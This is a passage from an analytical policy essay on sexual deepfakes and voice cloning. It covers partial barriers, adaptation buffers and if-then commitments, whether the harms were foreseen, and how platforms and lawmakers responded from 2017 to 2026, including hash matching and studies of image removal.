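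Kamachee and colleagues use the name "cat-out-of-the-bag" for the pessimistic argument that one company's restraint achieves nothing because capable models are already in circulation. They reply that a partial barrier still reduces harm, and their main comparison is online piracy. Pirated films remain available to anyone determined to find them, yet a 2023 study they cite found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. Many people who make intimate fakes are teenagers with little technical skill, whom a modest obstacle might stop. Early choices also spread, because later developers build on the first widely available models and datasets, as they did with LAION-5B. All Tech Is Human makes a similarly limited claim, that the Thorn measures aim to make misuse "less likely".

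The comparison with piracy has a weakness. A teenager who uses a nudify app doesn't fine-tune a model, because the app's owner has already done it. A barrier in the model has to stop or discourage that one skilled person, and if it fails, it does nothing to slow the app's customers. Partial barriers therefore work better when distribution sites also remove the modified models and app stores refuse the apps than when the developer acts alone.

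People who hold this view do not expect goodwill to produce this cooperation. Katzman and colleagues want greater liability for companies that skip a proper assessment, and Kamachee and colleagues add requirements to disclose safeguards. At present, developers that publish details of their safeguards attract more scrutiny than those that publish nothing, so a disclosure rule would have to apply to both.

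## The case for preparing defences before a capability spreads

A safeguard in one developer's model loses much of its value once someone else releases a comparable model without it. Some writers on AI policy conclude that restrictions can only delay the spread of a capability, but that the delay is worth having if governments and companies use it to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer, the limited period in which people know what abusers will soon be able to do but few abusers can do it yet.

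### Why restrictions wear out

The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Toner thinks policy on misuse has to account for the falling cost, because an abuser only needs a model that is good enough. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-3 as an example. Training it in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3.

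A government that wanted to keep such a capability rare would have to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Toner is writing about hacking and biological weapons, but the argument fits image abuse at least as well, because making a realistic fake nude doesn't require anything near the most advanced model.

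Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, and forecasters can identify a dangerous capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

### What people can prepare

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for measures that reduce the damage from a capability that has already spread. They divide the path to damage into five steps: development of the capability, its availability, harmful use, initial harm, and wider effects. Safeguards in a model and limits on access act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, through avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, for example through the threat of prosecution. Defence lowers the chance of success for those who try anyway. Remedy limits the damage afterwards.

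Bernardi's shorter account, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* (AI Resilience), applies the scheme to targeted scam emails. The measures include enforced laws, better spam filters, public warnings, and insurance or compensation for victims. Similar measures could be used against voice fraud, including extra bank checks on unusual transfers.

Sexual deepfakes fit this argument less easily. If the harm begins when an image circulates, a website can defend the person in it by blocking copies. If making the image is already a wrong, as Mahr argues, nobody can intervene between the use of the tool and the harm, so only avoidance and remedy remain.

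### A simple model of the buffer

If work on a defence starts when a capability is first demonstrated, people go unprotected only if the defence takes longer to build than the capability takes to become widely available. The unprotected period is the difference between those two times.

In image generation, a hosted model came out in April 2022 and a comparable open-weight one in August 2022, so the gap between them, G, was four months. A defence that takes two years to prepare, as a new law easily might, would have been ready in April 2024 if work had started when the hosted model came out. That would have left 20 months without protection after the open-weight release. The table shows how that figure changes with different assumptions.

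| Assumption | G | T | Months without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 24 | 20 |
| The open model arrives six months later | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| The defence takes half as long | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Work begins a year before the demonstration | 4 | 24 (12 already done) | 8 |
| The first model is itself open | 0 | 24 | 24 |

None of these changes closes the gap alone. If a defence takes two years to build and the buffer is four months, the work would have had to begin in August 2020.

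The model is crude. It treats a hosted tool as harmless until an open one appears, although users get round hosted filters. It counts months without protection, even though the number of victims matters more. It also assumes that work on the defence starts on the first day. An extra month of G shortens the unprotected period by a month only if people spend it building the defence. Otherwise that period is just as long and starts a month later.

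### Faster rules and promises made in advance

Lawmakers can shorten T by designing rules that are easy to revise. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) complain that legislatures tend to write a law and leave it unchanged for five or ten years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add a clause for general-purpose models while the Act was still being negotiated. If those models had taken off after the Act passed, it might have barely covered them. Reuel and Undheim want scheduled reviews, standing government committees that consult outside experts, and a quicker procedure for adopting the committees' recommendations. If state laws on intimate images had included such reviews, legislators could have extended the laws to synthetic images at the next review.

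Reuel and Undheim admit that quick revisions can leave loopholes and rest on too little analysis, that frequent changes make planning harder for businesses, and that industry may gain too much influence over the process. They suggest regular review dates, trial programmes and public consultation periods.

An if-then commitment can delay a capability's spread until protections are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has a specified dangerous capability, it will delay release, or even development, until specified protections are in place. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. For image generators, a developer might promise not to publish a model's weights if testers can make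 it undress a real person. The delay applies only to models from developers who keep their promise. Karnofsky therefore allows early voluntary commitments an escape clause for when a less careful rival is about to pull ahead, and expects that regulation will eventually have to take over.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that followed. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) says the commitment pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons. But its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and more powerful models were available by the time the slower laboratory studies ended. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause partly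 because an executive saw little sense in making such a promise alone while competitors raced ahead. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky himself argued for the change.

Thresholds would be less of a problem for image tools, since testers can look at the pictures, but competitors would be just as much of a problem. Karnofsky also warns that harms which build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate and may be better dealt with as they occur. The harm from sexual deepfakes does build up that way, but it is easy to anticipate, so his warning only partly applies.

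### The dispute over temporary limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distrust limits on access more than Toner does. *AI as Normal Technology* urges policymakers to reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, and to pursue resilience, meaning preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. A policy that depends on a few guarded models fails all at once if someone leaks or copies one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model usually lacks the context needed to detect misuse, such as whether a persuasive email is marketing or a scam, so they would put the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training. This argument is less convincing for nudify tools, because a developer gives up little by refusing every request to undress someone.

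In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time. But they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by "at most a few months". Extending that gap would mean restricting open-weight models and even paid access to hosted ones, and they expect governments that begin imposing such restrictions to keep asking for more power.

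Toner shares their fear of a permanent regime but still favours delaying open releases by months or years. She finds that many people who call for nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for the same purpose. Karnofsky's commitments go furthest, since they can hold a model back indefinitely. All these writers want society to build defences, so they mainly disagree about whether a short restriction will stay short.

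### Cyber-capable models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important systems so that they could repair their code before others had similar tools. OpenAI responded a week later with its own cyber model, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported was intended for thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of security teams.

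The lead over competitors was brief. By 7 May, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders. A source told Axios that the model was roughly on a par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). Because OpenAI also limited access, G did not end, but its length now depended on two companies. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) estimate from past trends that open-weight models trail the best models by about eight months.

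Organisations that control their own code used the time to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, struggled to keep up. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The mailing-list host Openwall (2026) recorded Anthropic's public count that day, across all severities, as 1,596 reported and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) reported totals of 5,087 and 629. The share patched had doubled to about 12%, but the number reported and still unpatched had tripled to nearly 4,500. Anthropic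 may have missed some repairs, and a patch protects only the users who install it. The security firm VulnCheck calculated that after five months fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer.

The model had made it possible to find flaws much faster than people could check and repair them. Ee and Kraprayoon see the same danger in China's experience of Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but China's vaccines were weaker than Western ones and many elderly people were unvaccinated, so lifting the controls led to a wave of deaths.

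Limited access had other drawbacks. The security expert Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld details and expected outsiders to trust it. The US government's response was also erratic, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) recount in *The Next Mythos Moments*. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for showing models to officials before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. This partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's fear that limits escalate, although officials reversed these within weeks. A worldwide ban also takes a tool away from the people using it for defence.

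*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic widened access to about 150 more organisations in June. In October, Anthropic extended access to vetted security professionals at three levels. Nobody knows how many attacks the head start prevented, because no comparable model was released without one.

Software may also be the easiest case. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been enough for companies such as Mozilla to prepare, whereas vaccines and stockpiles against biological attack take far longer. A model that finds a software flaw also helps the owner fix it, but access to an image generator doesn't let a schoolgirl make her own photos safe. Early access could help companies build detection tools and learn what to block, but most other defences against deepfakes, such as laws, removal systems and trained school staff, don't depend on having the model.

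### Who pays before there are victims

Advocates of adaptation often point to road safety. AI Resilience notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles grew, thanks to measures such as seatbelts, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. But complaints about car safety had peaked in 1965, after many thousands of deaths. Smoking is a worse precedent because, as Bernardi and colleagues concede, society took decades to act after the damage was widely understood. In both cases, the defences came after the harm was visible.

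During the buffer before a capability spreads, there are no victims yet to argue for a defence. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience is also neglected because it is politically harder. It needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while restricting an AI company may take a single executive order and puts the cost on the company. Ee and Kraprayoon expect security firms to neglect hospitals and water utilities too, because small, varied customers offer little profit. They want governments to fund tools directly or promise to buy them, and suggest that banks and pension funds contribute because a collapse in software security would hurt them.

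Reuel and Undheim propose standing funding for governance and safety, perhaps 3% of AI investment. They cite a forecast of nearly $200 billion in annual AI investment worldwide by 2025, which would yield about $6 billion a year. Such a levy would remove the need to persuade anyone about each new risk, although somebody would still have to choose which defences to fund.

Defences against voice fraud are more likely to attract private money than defences against sexual deepfakes, because a bank that may have to refund customers saves money by preventing fraud. No large institution loses money when someone makes a fake nude of a classmate, so defences against sexual deepfakes would probably need public funds or a legal duty on platforms.

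### When the buffer is close to zero

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. G can fall to zero if the first capable model is open-weight, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable. People are then unprotected for the whole of T, and limited release cannot help because the capability is already public.

Defences already in place when a capability spreads can work without delay. *AI as Normal Technology* favours measures that are useful however AI develops. A law against sharing intimate images without consent, whether real or synthetic, is one example. Legislators can pass it without knowing which model is coming, and it will already cover images from the next generator.

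The length of the buffer for sexual deepfakes therefore depends on the starting point. For defences against a particular image generator, it was four months in 2022. For defences that work whatever software made the picture, it began with the first face swaps in 2017 and lasted almost five years, until the open-weight generator arrived. That is more than twice the two years assumed for the defence, yet most states did not extend their intimate-image laws to synthetic pictures in that time.

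## Were the harms foreseen?

Collingridge's dilemma assumes that the harms of a new technology are hard to foresee, while supporters of safeguards before release think the abuse of image and voice tools was obvious in advance. Dated warnings from 2016 onwards allow a partial test, but some warnings are more specific than others. A warning that people will misuse a tool gives its maker a reason to watch for trouble, while one that names the misuse gives the maker something to block. A forecast of how common the misuse will be, and how soon it will come, also helps a government decide what to spend before there are victims.

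### Voices

In November 2016 Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, demonstrated VoCo, research software that learned a voice from about 20 minutes of speech and then spoke whatever the user typed. O'Brien (2016) noted that Photoshop takes skill, but anyone who could type could use VoCo. Eddy Borges Rey, a media lecturer at the University of Stirling and the most widely quoted critic, worried about the effect on lawyers and journalists who rely on recordings as evidence (The Register, *What's that, Adobe?*, 2016).

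Matt Lewis of the cybersecurity company NCC Group came closer to predicting what happened. In Archer's *“Magic” voice editor stirs concern over possible voice fraud & trickery*, he expected attackers to pose as a victim's friends or relatives. The article linked this to the grandparent scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, and to staged kidnappings. Lewis was somewhat reassured that so much of a victim's speech would be difficult to collect secretly. According to IT Business' *Future Adobe products could let you put words into someone’s mouth*, VoCo's developer, Zeyu Jin, promised research on watermarking and detection and hoped that users would show "personal constraint". Adobe never released VoCo.

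Five months later the obstacle Lewis had described was much smaller. Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, announced software that needed one minute of speech to copy a voice. ISPR's *Lyrebird is a voice mimic for the fake news era* quotes a warning published by the company's founders that the technology could mislead diplomats and enable fraud and identity theft. They proposed to release it anyway. The company argued that making the software available to everyone would remove the danger, because people would learn that voices can be copied (The Next Web, 2017). This prediction was wrong, since cloned voices went on deceiving people long after the technology was well known.

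In *Forging Voice*, the security expert Schneier (2017) considered real-time forgery a greater risk than fake recordings, and imagined an attacker phoning a victim while posing as someone they know. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice* that convincing real-time copying was still a few years away.

The first widely reported case came in March 2019, when a caller who sounded like a chief executive obtained about €220,000 from a British energy company. Its insurer believed that the criminals had used voice-cloning software. Cloned voices in fake family emergencies took longer to become a public concern. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned consumers about them in March 2023, more than six years after Lewis described the danger. The specialists had correctly predicted the misuse, and Baumann's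 rough timing was reasonable, but none of them estimated how many people would lose money.

### Faces and bodies

Sexual deepfakes had no comparable early warning. The Archer article on VoCo came close when it explained voice editing by comparing it to pasting someone's head onto a nude body and circulating the picture. Thirteen months later, Reddit users began doing the same thing with face-swapping software. Fake nudes were already a familiar abuse of photo editing in 2016, but the people discussing the new tools were thinking about evidence, fraud and false news.

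The best-known early report on AI misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), has the same gap. It drew on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017 and considered only technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. Its 26 co-authors, including Toner, expected fabricated videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks, and speech synthesis used for impersonation. They also predicted that criminals would invent uses nobody had foreseen. One such use, face-swapped pornography, spread in late 2017, before they had finished writing. They added a paragraph on it, but treated it as an early sign that people would stop trusting video and did not discuss the harm to the women shown.

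Brundage and colleagues asked researchers to consider assessing risks before publication and, in some cases, sharing less. The clearest later example of such caution was OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. The first measures against sexual deepfakes came from outside the research community. Under pressure from news coverage, Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in the month their report appeared.

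*Deep Fakes*, the first major legal analysis, by the law professors Chesney and Citron (2018), appeared in July 2018. Sexual deepfakes were already seven months old, so the paper described that harm rather than predicting it. Chesney and Citron did expect the technology to reach unsophisticated users quickly and widely. Eleven months later came DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs, and Ding and colleagues put its active users at more than 95,000. Citron testified to the House Intelligence Committee in June 2019, but the hearing was about national security.

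By 2022 there was clear precedent for these harms. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August, and on 20 September Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to the president's national security adviser and science office. In the letter, archived by Vote Smart, she argued that the company "knew or should have known" that people would misuse the model. Users were already making pornography of real people, so that part of the letter described an existing harm. Eshoo also thought people were probably making sexual images of real children on their own computers, where nobody could see. Thirteen months later the Internet Watch Foundation reported thousands of AI-generated abuse images of children on a single forum.

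The letter contains better evidence that the harms were foreseen than Eshoo's own predictions. Before the release, Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that anyone who wanted to make sexual or offensive images should do so on their own hardware once the model was out. The company therefore expected people to use the model this way, though Mostaque's message does not mention images of real people.

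Eshoo asked officials to consider export controls, but the government placed none on the model. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, reported the release of version 2.0 two months after the letter and called the company's choices controversial. One choice was to remove sexual images from the training data, although it is unclear whether the letter influenced that decision.

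Ryan Khurana, chief of staff at the AI company WOMBO.ai, responded to Eshoo in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). Khurana did not deny that people would misuse the model, but wanted the law to punish the person responsible afterwards, as it would with Photoshop. On this view, correctly predicting misuse does not settle whether to restrict a tool.

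The last warning was about a single product, xAI's image and video generator, Grok Imagine. In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy" setting, and a journalist testing it received topless videos of a famous singer without asking for nudity. RAINN, the largest US organisation against sexual violence, responded with *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. On 14 August a coalition of consumer and privacy groups asked the FTC and attorneys general to investigate (Tech Justice Law Project, *TJLP Joins Coalition in Requesting Investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"*, 2025). In December users of X had Grok make thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. RAINN was right about the company and the harm, although most of the December images came from editing photographs in public replies, not from the video setting. In its January 2026 *Statement on Use of xAI's Grok To Produce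 Child Sexual Abuse Material*, RAINN blamed the company's "repeated failures" to add basic safeguards.

The table compares each warning with an early, well-documented case of the misuse it described. Every author foresaw misuse of some kind.

| Warning | Later case | Months between | Named the misuse? | Gave scale or timing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to VoCo, November 2016 | Energy company fraud, March 2019 | 28 | Yes, but only the security specialist | No |
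| Lyrebird's statement, April 2017 | The same fraud | 23 | In general terms | No |
| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | The same fraud | 13 | Voice impersonation yes; sexual deepfakes only after they appeared | A five-year horizon |
| Chesney and Citron, July 2018 | DeepNude, June 2019 | 11 | Yes | Rapid spread, without dates |
| Eshoo's letter, September 2022 | Report on abuse images of children, October 2023 | 13 | Yes | No |
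| RAINN, August 2025 | Grok images on X, December 2025 | 4 | Yes | No |

### Elections and the 2019 count

Much of the public discussion in these years was about politics. AFP's January 2019 news story *Misinformation woes could multiply with 'deepfake' videos* opened with a faked politician and a film star in a fake adult movie, then focused on misinformation and named hackers and state actors as the people to fear.

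That autumn Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed detection software, reported finding 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice as many as in December 2018. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and all the people shown in the pornographic videos it analysed were women. The four most popular websites devoted to deepfake pornography had drawn more than 134 million views.

Deeptrace's method limits what the figure can show. The company counted videos on public websites, mostly from a few sites dedicated to sexual deepfakes. It could not count videos that people shared privately, whether sexual or political. It did not count still images or audio, so the figure excludes the energy company fraud. Each video counted equally, no matter how many people watched it. The Counter Extremism Project's *Deep Fakes* also describes a political harm that a count of videos cannot measure, in which the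 mere existence of the technology causes disruption at a tense moment because people suspect that a genuine video is fake.

Even so, a share of 96% is too large for these gaps to reverse the count's result for public video. In 2019 people were mainly using the technology to make sexual images of women. Political deepfakes came later, including a fake video in which Ukraine's president told his people to surrender. But The Washington Times (2023) reported that in September 2023 the National Security Agency and the FBI still saw only limited signs of significant use by states such as Russia and China.

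A later count by the security company Recorded Future (2024) found a quite different mix, with 26.8% of the deepfakes it examined promoting scams, 15.8% electioneering and 10.9% sexual. But it covered only fakes of public figures, which leaves out the private women and girls whom nudify apps target, so the two counts don't establish that sexual deepfakes became less common. Together with Ball's review of the 2024 election, they suggest that the political forecasts described a real misuse but greatly overestimated how soon it would matter.

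### Allowing for hindsight

People tend to overrate how predictable events were once they know the outcome, a tendency called hindsight bias. A campaigner called the Grok scandal "an entirely predictable and avoidable atrocity", according to Daily Citizen's *X’s ‘Grok’ Generates Pornographic Images of Real People on Demand*. The claim is fair, but only because RAINN had made the prediction in August.

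Looking back at old warnings creates a similar problem, since those that came true are easier to find. Brundage and colleagues partly avoid this because they published a whole set of scenarios in advance. In one of them, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister. No attack of that kind had been reported by early 2023, when the five-year period they considered ended. They had presented the scenarios as illustrations and said that some might never happen, but a reader in 2018 could not have known that voice impersonation deserved more attention than the robot.

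Other warnings are too vague to judge right or wrong. An expert quoted by IEEE Spectrum feared that fake audio and video would cause a wider loss of trust, but nobody has measured how much deepfakes contribute to it.

Some harms are also missing from the warnings. Neither Eshoo's letter nor the main text of the 2018 report mentions schoolchildren making fake nudes of each other, which later became a problem for schools in many countries. Researchers guessed wrong about where abusive images would appear, as Grok's public replies on X later showed. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, caution that the misuses of general models can be hard to foresee. But their list of likely misuses includes removing clothing from existing pictures, which Grok's users did in 2025.

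### Lacking, or available and ignored

The case for waiting is strongest for the first appearance of sexual deepfakes in 2017. No prominent expert had warned of them, and a warning would have been of little use, because the software came from an anonymous hobbyist rather than a company that could have held it back. Supporters of waiting are also right that almost nobody predicted the scale or timing of the harms. This matters most for costly measures, such as new agencies or compulsory detection systems, because a government has to judge how much harm they would prevent.

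To build a filter against undressing real people, a designer only has to know that some users will try it, and by 2018 everyone in the field could know this from experience. The developers of the 2022 image generators and of Grok could have foreseen the harm, but they either did not act on it or acted only after release. Lyrebird and Stability both went ahead expecting misuse, and Khurana's defence of Stability shows why a better forecast might not have changed their minds. They disagreed with their critics about who should bear responsibility for the abuse. Adobe had received vaguer warnings than xAI but did not release its software to the public.

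Most of the intervals in the table leave little time to prepare defences. A new law can take about two years, and only the reaction to VoCo came more than two years before the harm. Earlier harms gave more warning than predictions did, since almost five years passed between the first face swaps and Stable Diffusion.

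## Sexual deepfakes from 2017 to 2026: how platforms and lawmakers responded

On 11 December 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was putting the faces of famous actresses into pornographic videos. No US state then had a law that explicitly mentioned such fakes. Over the following years, companies and governments responded to each new way of making or spreading them, starting with the websites where people posted them.

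### Reddit's ban and where its users went

A forum named after the Reddit user soon had more than 90,000 subscribers, and in January 2018 someone released a program that automated most of the process for people who could not code. Twitter and the pornography site Pornhub announced on 6 February 2018 that they would treat sexual deepfakes as non-consensual material. Reddit closed the forum the next day and extended its rule against "involuntary pornography" to faked images.

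Ding and colleagues report that many of the forum's members moved to MrDeepFakes. The site opened in 2018, according to The Independent's *Massive deepfake AI porn site shutting down for good*. It hosted the videos, ran forums where experienced members helped beginners, and let people pay for custom fakes. The makers of a popular face-swapping program sent their users there for technical support. The site eventually had more than 650,000 users.

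Displacement occurs when a ban moves an activity elsewhere without ending it. Deepfake communities have also moved through Telegram, Discord and anonymous message boards. Still, the size of MrDeepFakes does not prove that Reddit's ban was useless, because most of the site's 650,000 users cannot have come from a forum of 90,000 subscribers, and the tools became far easier to use while the site was growing. Nobody counted how many subscribers lost interest after February 2018. The ban also stopped Reddit from showing the material to its general audience, but the committed members now had a site of their own, whose owners had no wish to police them.

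### DeepNude and the first state laws

DeepNude, an early nudify app, went on sale for Windows and Linux on 23 June 2019. Motherboard reported on it on 26 June, and the anonymous developer withdrew it the next day, saying that too many people were likely to misuse it but conceding that copies would keep circulating. Because the program ran on the buyer's own computer, the withdrawal stopped new sales but did not disable existing copies. People posted copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, which removed several in July.

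Virginia's law against sexual deepfakes took effect on 1 July 2019, extending an existing ban on sharing intimate images to "falsely created" ones. Legislators had approved it that spring, before the DeepNude app went on sale, but it covered the app's output because it applied to shared images regardless of the software used to make them. It did not cover selling the app or keeping its images private. California's governor signed a law on 3 October 2019 that let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves from 1 January 2020.

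Legislators gave political deepfakes as much attention as sexual ones in 2019. A Texas law in force from 1 September covered only videos intended to influence an election, and California's governor signed a similar law on the same day as the state's law on sexual deepfakes. That autumn, Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfakes it counted were pornographic.

### How hash matching blocks copies

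On 2 December 2021 the British charity SWGfL, which runs a helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, launched StopNCII with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The service lets adults ask several platforms at once to block an image. It uses hash matching, in which a computer reduces each picture to a short string of digits, called a hash, and compares the hashes instead of the pictures.

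Someone who fears that an image will spread selects it on their own phone or computer. The device calculates its hash and sends StopNCII only the hash, not the image. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, which compare it with the hashes of pictures on their own services and can review and remove any matches.

An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel changes, so an abuser could defeat it by saving the picture again. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, fingerprints that stay almost the same as long as the picture looks almost the same. Facebook published a widely used one, PDQ, in 2019. It shrinks the picture to a 64 by 64 grid of grey squares, measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark, and writes a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for each weaker one.

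To compare two pictures, the platform counts the positions at which their 256 digits differ. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 positions, as two rows of 256 coin tosses would. Pictures that differ in 31 or fewer positions usually count as a match, so the platform catches a lower-quality copy that differs from the original in, say, 10.

Larger edits, such as cropping or mirroring a picture, can push a copy past the limit because they move its patterns of light and dark. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, call hashing only a partial solution because people can easily alter an image and upload it again. A platform could raise the limit to catch more altered copies, but it would then block more innocent pictures.

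New fakes are a bigger gap in hash matching than edited copies. A hash describes one picture and contains no information about who is in it or whether that person agreed. If an abuser makes a second fake from a different photo of the same woman, its hash will be unrelated to the first, and no platform will recognise it unless she obtains a copy and submits that too. A nudify app can produce another within minutes. Hash matching therefore gives most protection when the risk is that one known picture will spread, such as a private photograph held by a former partner.

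Platforms had used the same technique against child abuse images since 2009, with a system called PhotoDNA. Nobody may lawfully post those images, so a platform can remove any it recognises. Li and colleagues explain that adult images are harder to judge because non-consensual ones appear alongside pictures that adults have chosen to publish. X (formerly Twitter) allows consensual nudity, and its moderators usually cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, so they depend on reports.

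### Nudify apps become an industry

Text-to-image generators reached the public in 2022, and businesses soon used them to build nudify services. Ding and colleagues cite a finding by Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, that 34 of these services drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Graphika also found that links referring people to such services on Reddit and X had increased by 2,000% that year. Reddit and X had banned sexual deepfakes in February 2018, but their bans dealt with the images, and the services were now advertising tools for making them. The visitor figure doesn't show how many people were victims, since some visitors will have uploaded no photos and others many.

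Search engines helped people find the services. The independent researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches that combined the names of 100 public figures with the word "deepfake", and 99.69% of the searches returned a sexual deepfake site on the first page. People who wanted such material therefore needed no special knowledge to find it, but the figure is weak evidence of what users who weren't looking for deepfakes came across. Journalists also documented thousands of advertisements for nudify apps on Instagram.

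### A famous singer's case and South Korea's law

Sexual deepfakes of a famous singer spread on X on 24 and 25 January 2024. One post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. On 27 January X blocked all searches for the singer's name, then lifted the block two days later. Reporters traced some of the pictures to a Telegram group whose members had used a free Microsoft image generator, and Microsoft tightened its filters. On 30 January a group of US senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or share such images.

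In May of that year, Google changed its advertising policy to ban advertisements for deepfake pornography services, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports. In August, San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. The lawsuit targeted the makers of the tools, whereas most state laws then in force applied only to people who shared the images.

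South Korea had already made it a crime to make a sexual deepfake in June 2020, but prosecutors had to show that the maker intended to distribute it. In August 2024 students and journalists exposed Telegram groups in which members shared fakes of women and girls, sorted in some cases by school or university. The National Assembly passed an amended law on 26 September, and it took effect on 16 October. Prosecutors no longer have to prove an intention to distribute, and the maximum sentence for making a fake rose to seven years. Anyone who knowingly possesses, buys, stores or watches one can go to prison for up to three years.

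The Korean law therefore also covers group members who only view the deepfakes. Its weakness is that violations are hard to detect, because private chats have no public page for victims or police to find. Ding and colleagues note that some schools in South Korea and Australia have taken the more basic precaution of letting pupils keep their photos out of the yearbook.

### What a report to a platform achieved

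Before any US law required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, each platform set its own policy for handling reports of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested X's policy. They used AI to invent five people and make 50 realistic nude images of them, then posted the images from ten new accounts. They reported 25 images through X's form for non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringements under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice.

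In a 21-day study, X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that posted them. It removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity and took no action against the accounts that posted those. The lead author, Qiwei Li, told the university's news service, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*).

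The experiment covered one platform and 50 pictures that few people saw, so it cannot show how X treats a report about an image that is attracting attention. But the two groups contained the same kind of images and their results differed completely, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Few deepfake victims could have used the copyright form. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a person whose face appears in a fake made from someone else's picture has no copyright in it. Victims who do hold the copyright must give their full name and address to make a claim, and many pay a service to handle it.

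Copyright reports were also much less effective outside X. In *A Law of One's Own* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues studied copyright reports about intimate images across many web hosts and found that only 4% of the reported addresses were gone within 48 hours. The domains reported most often for non-commercial material were small websites, not the large platforms. A small site in another country probably has less to fear from an American legal notice than X does. Both studies recommend a law specific to intimate images, and the second adds that it would have to be enforceable against small sites.

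### The provider behind MrDeepFakes, and the app stores

On 5 May 2025, visitors to MrDeepFakes found a shutdown notice in place of its videos and forums, 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported. "A critical service provider has terminated service permanently," the operators wrote, adding that they had lost data and would not relaunch. The site had hosted fakes of celebrities and of several people who were not public figures, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

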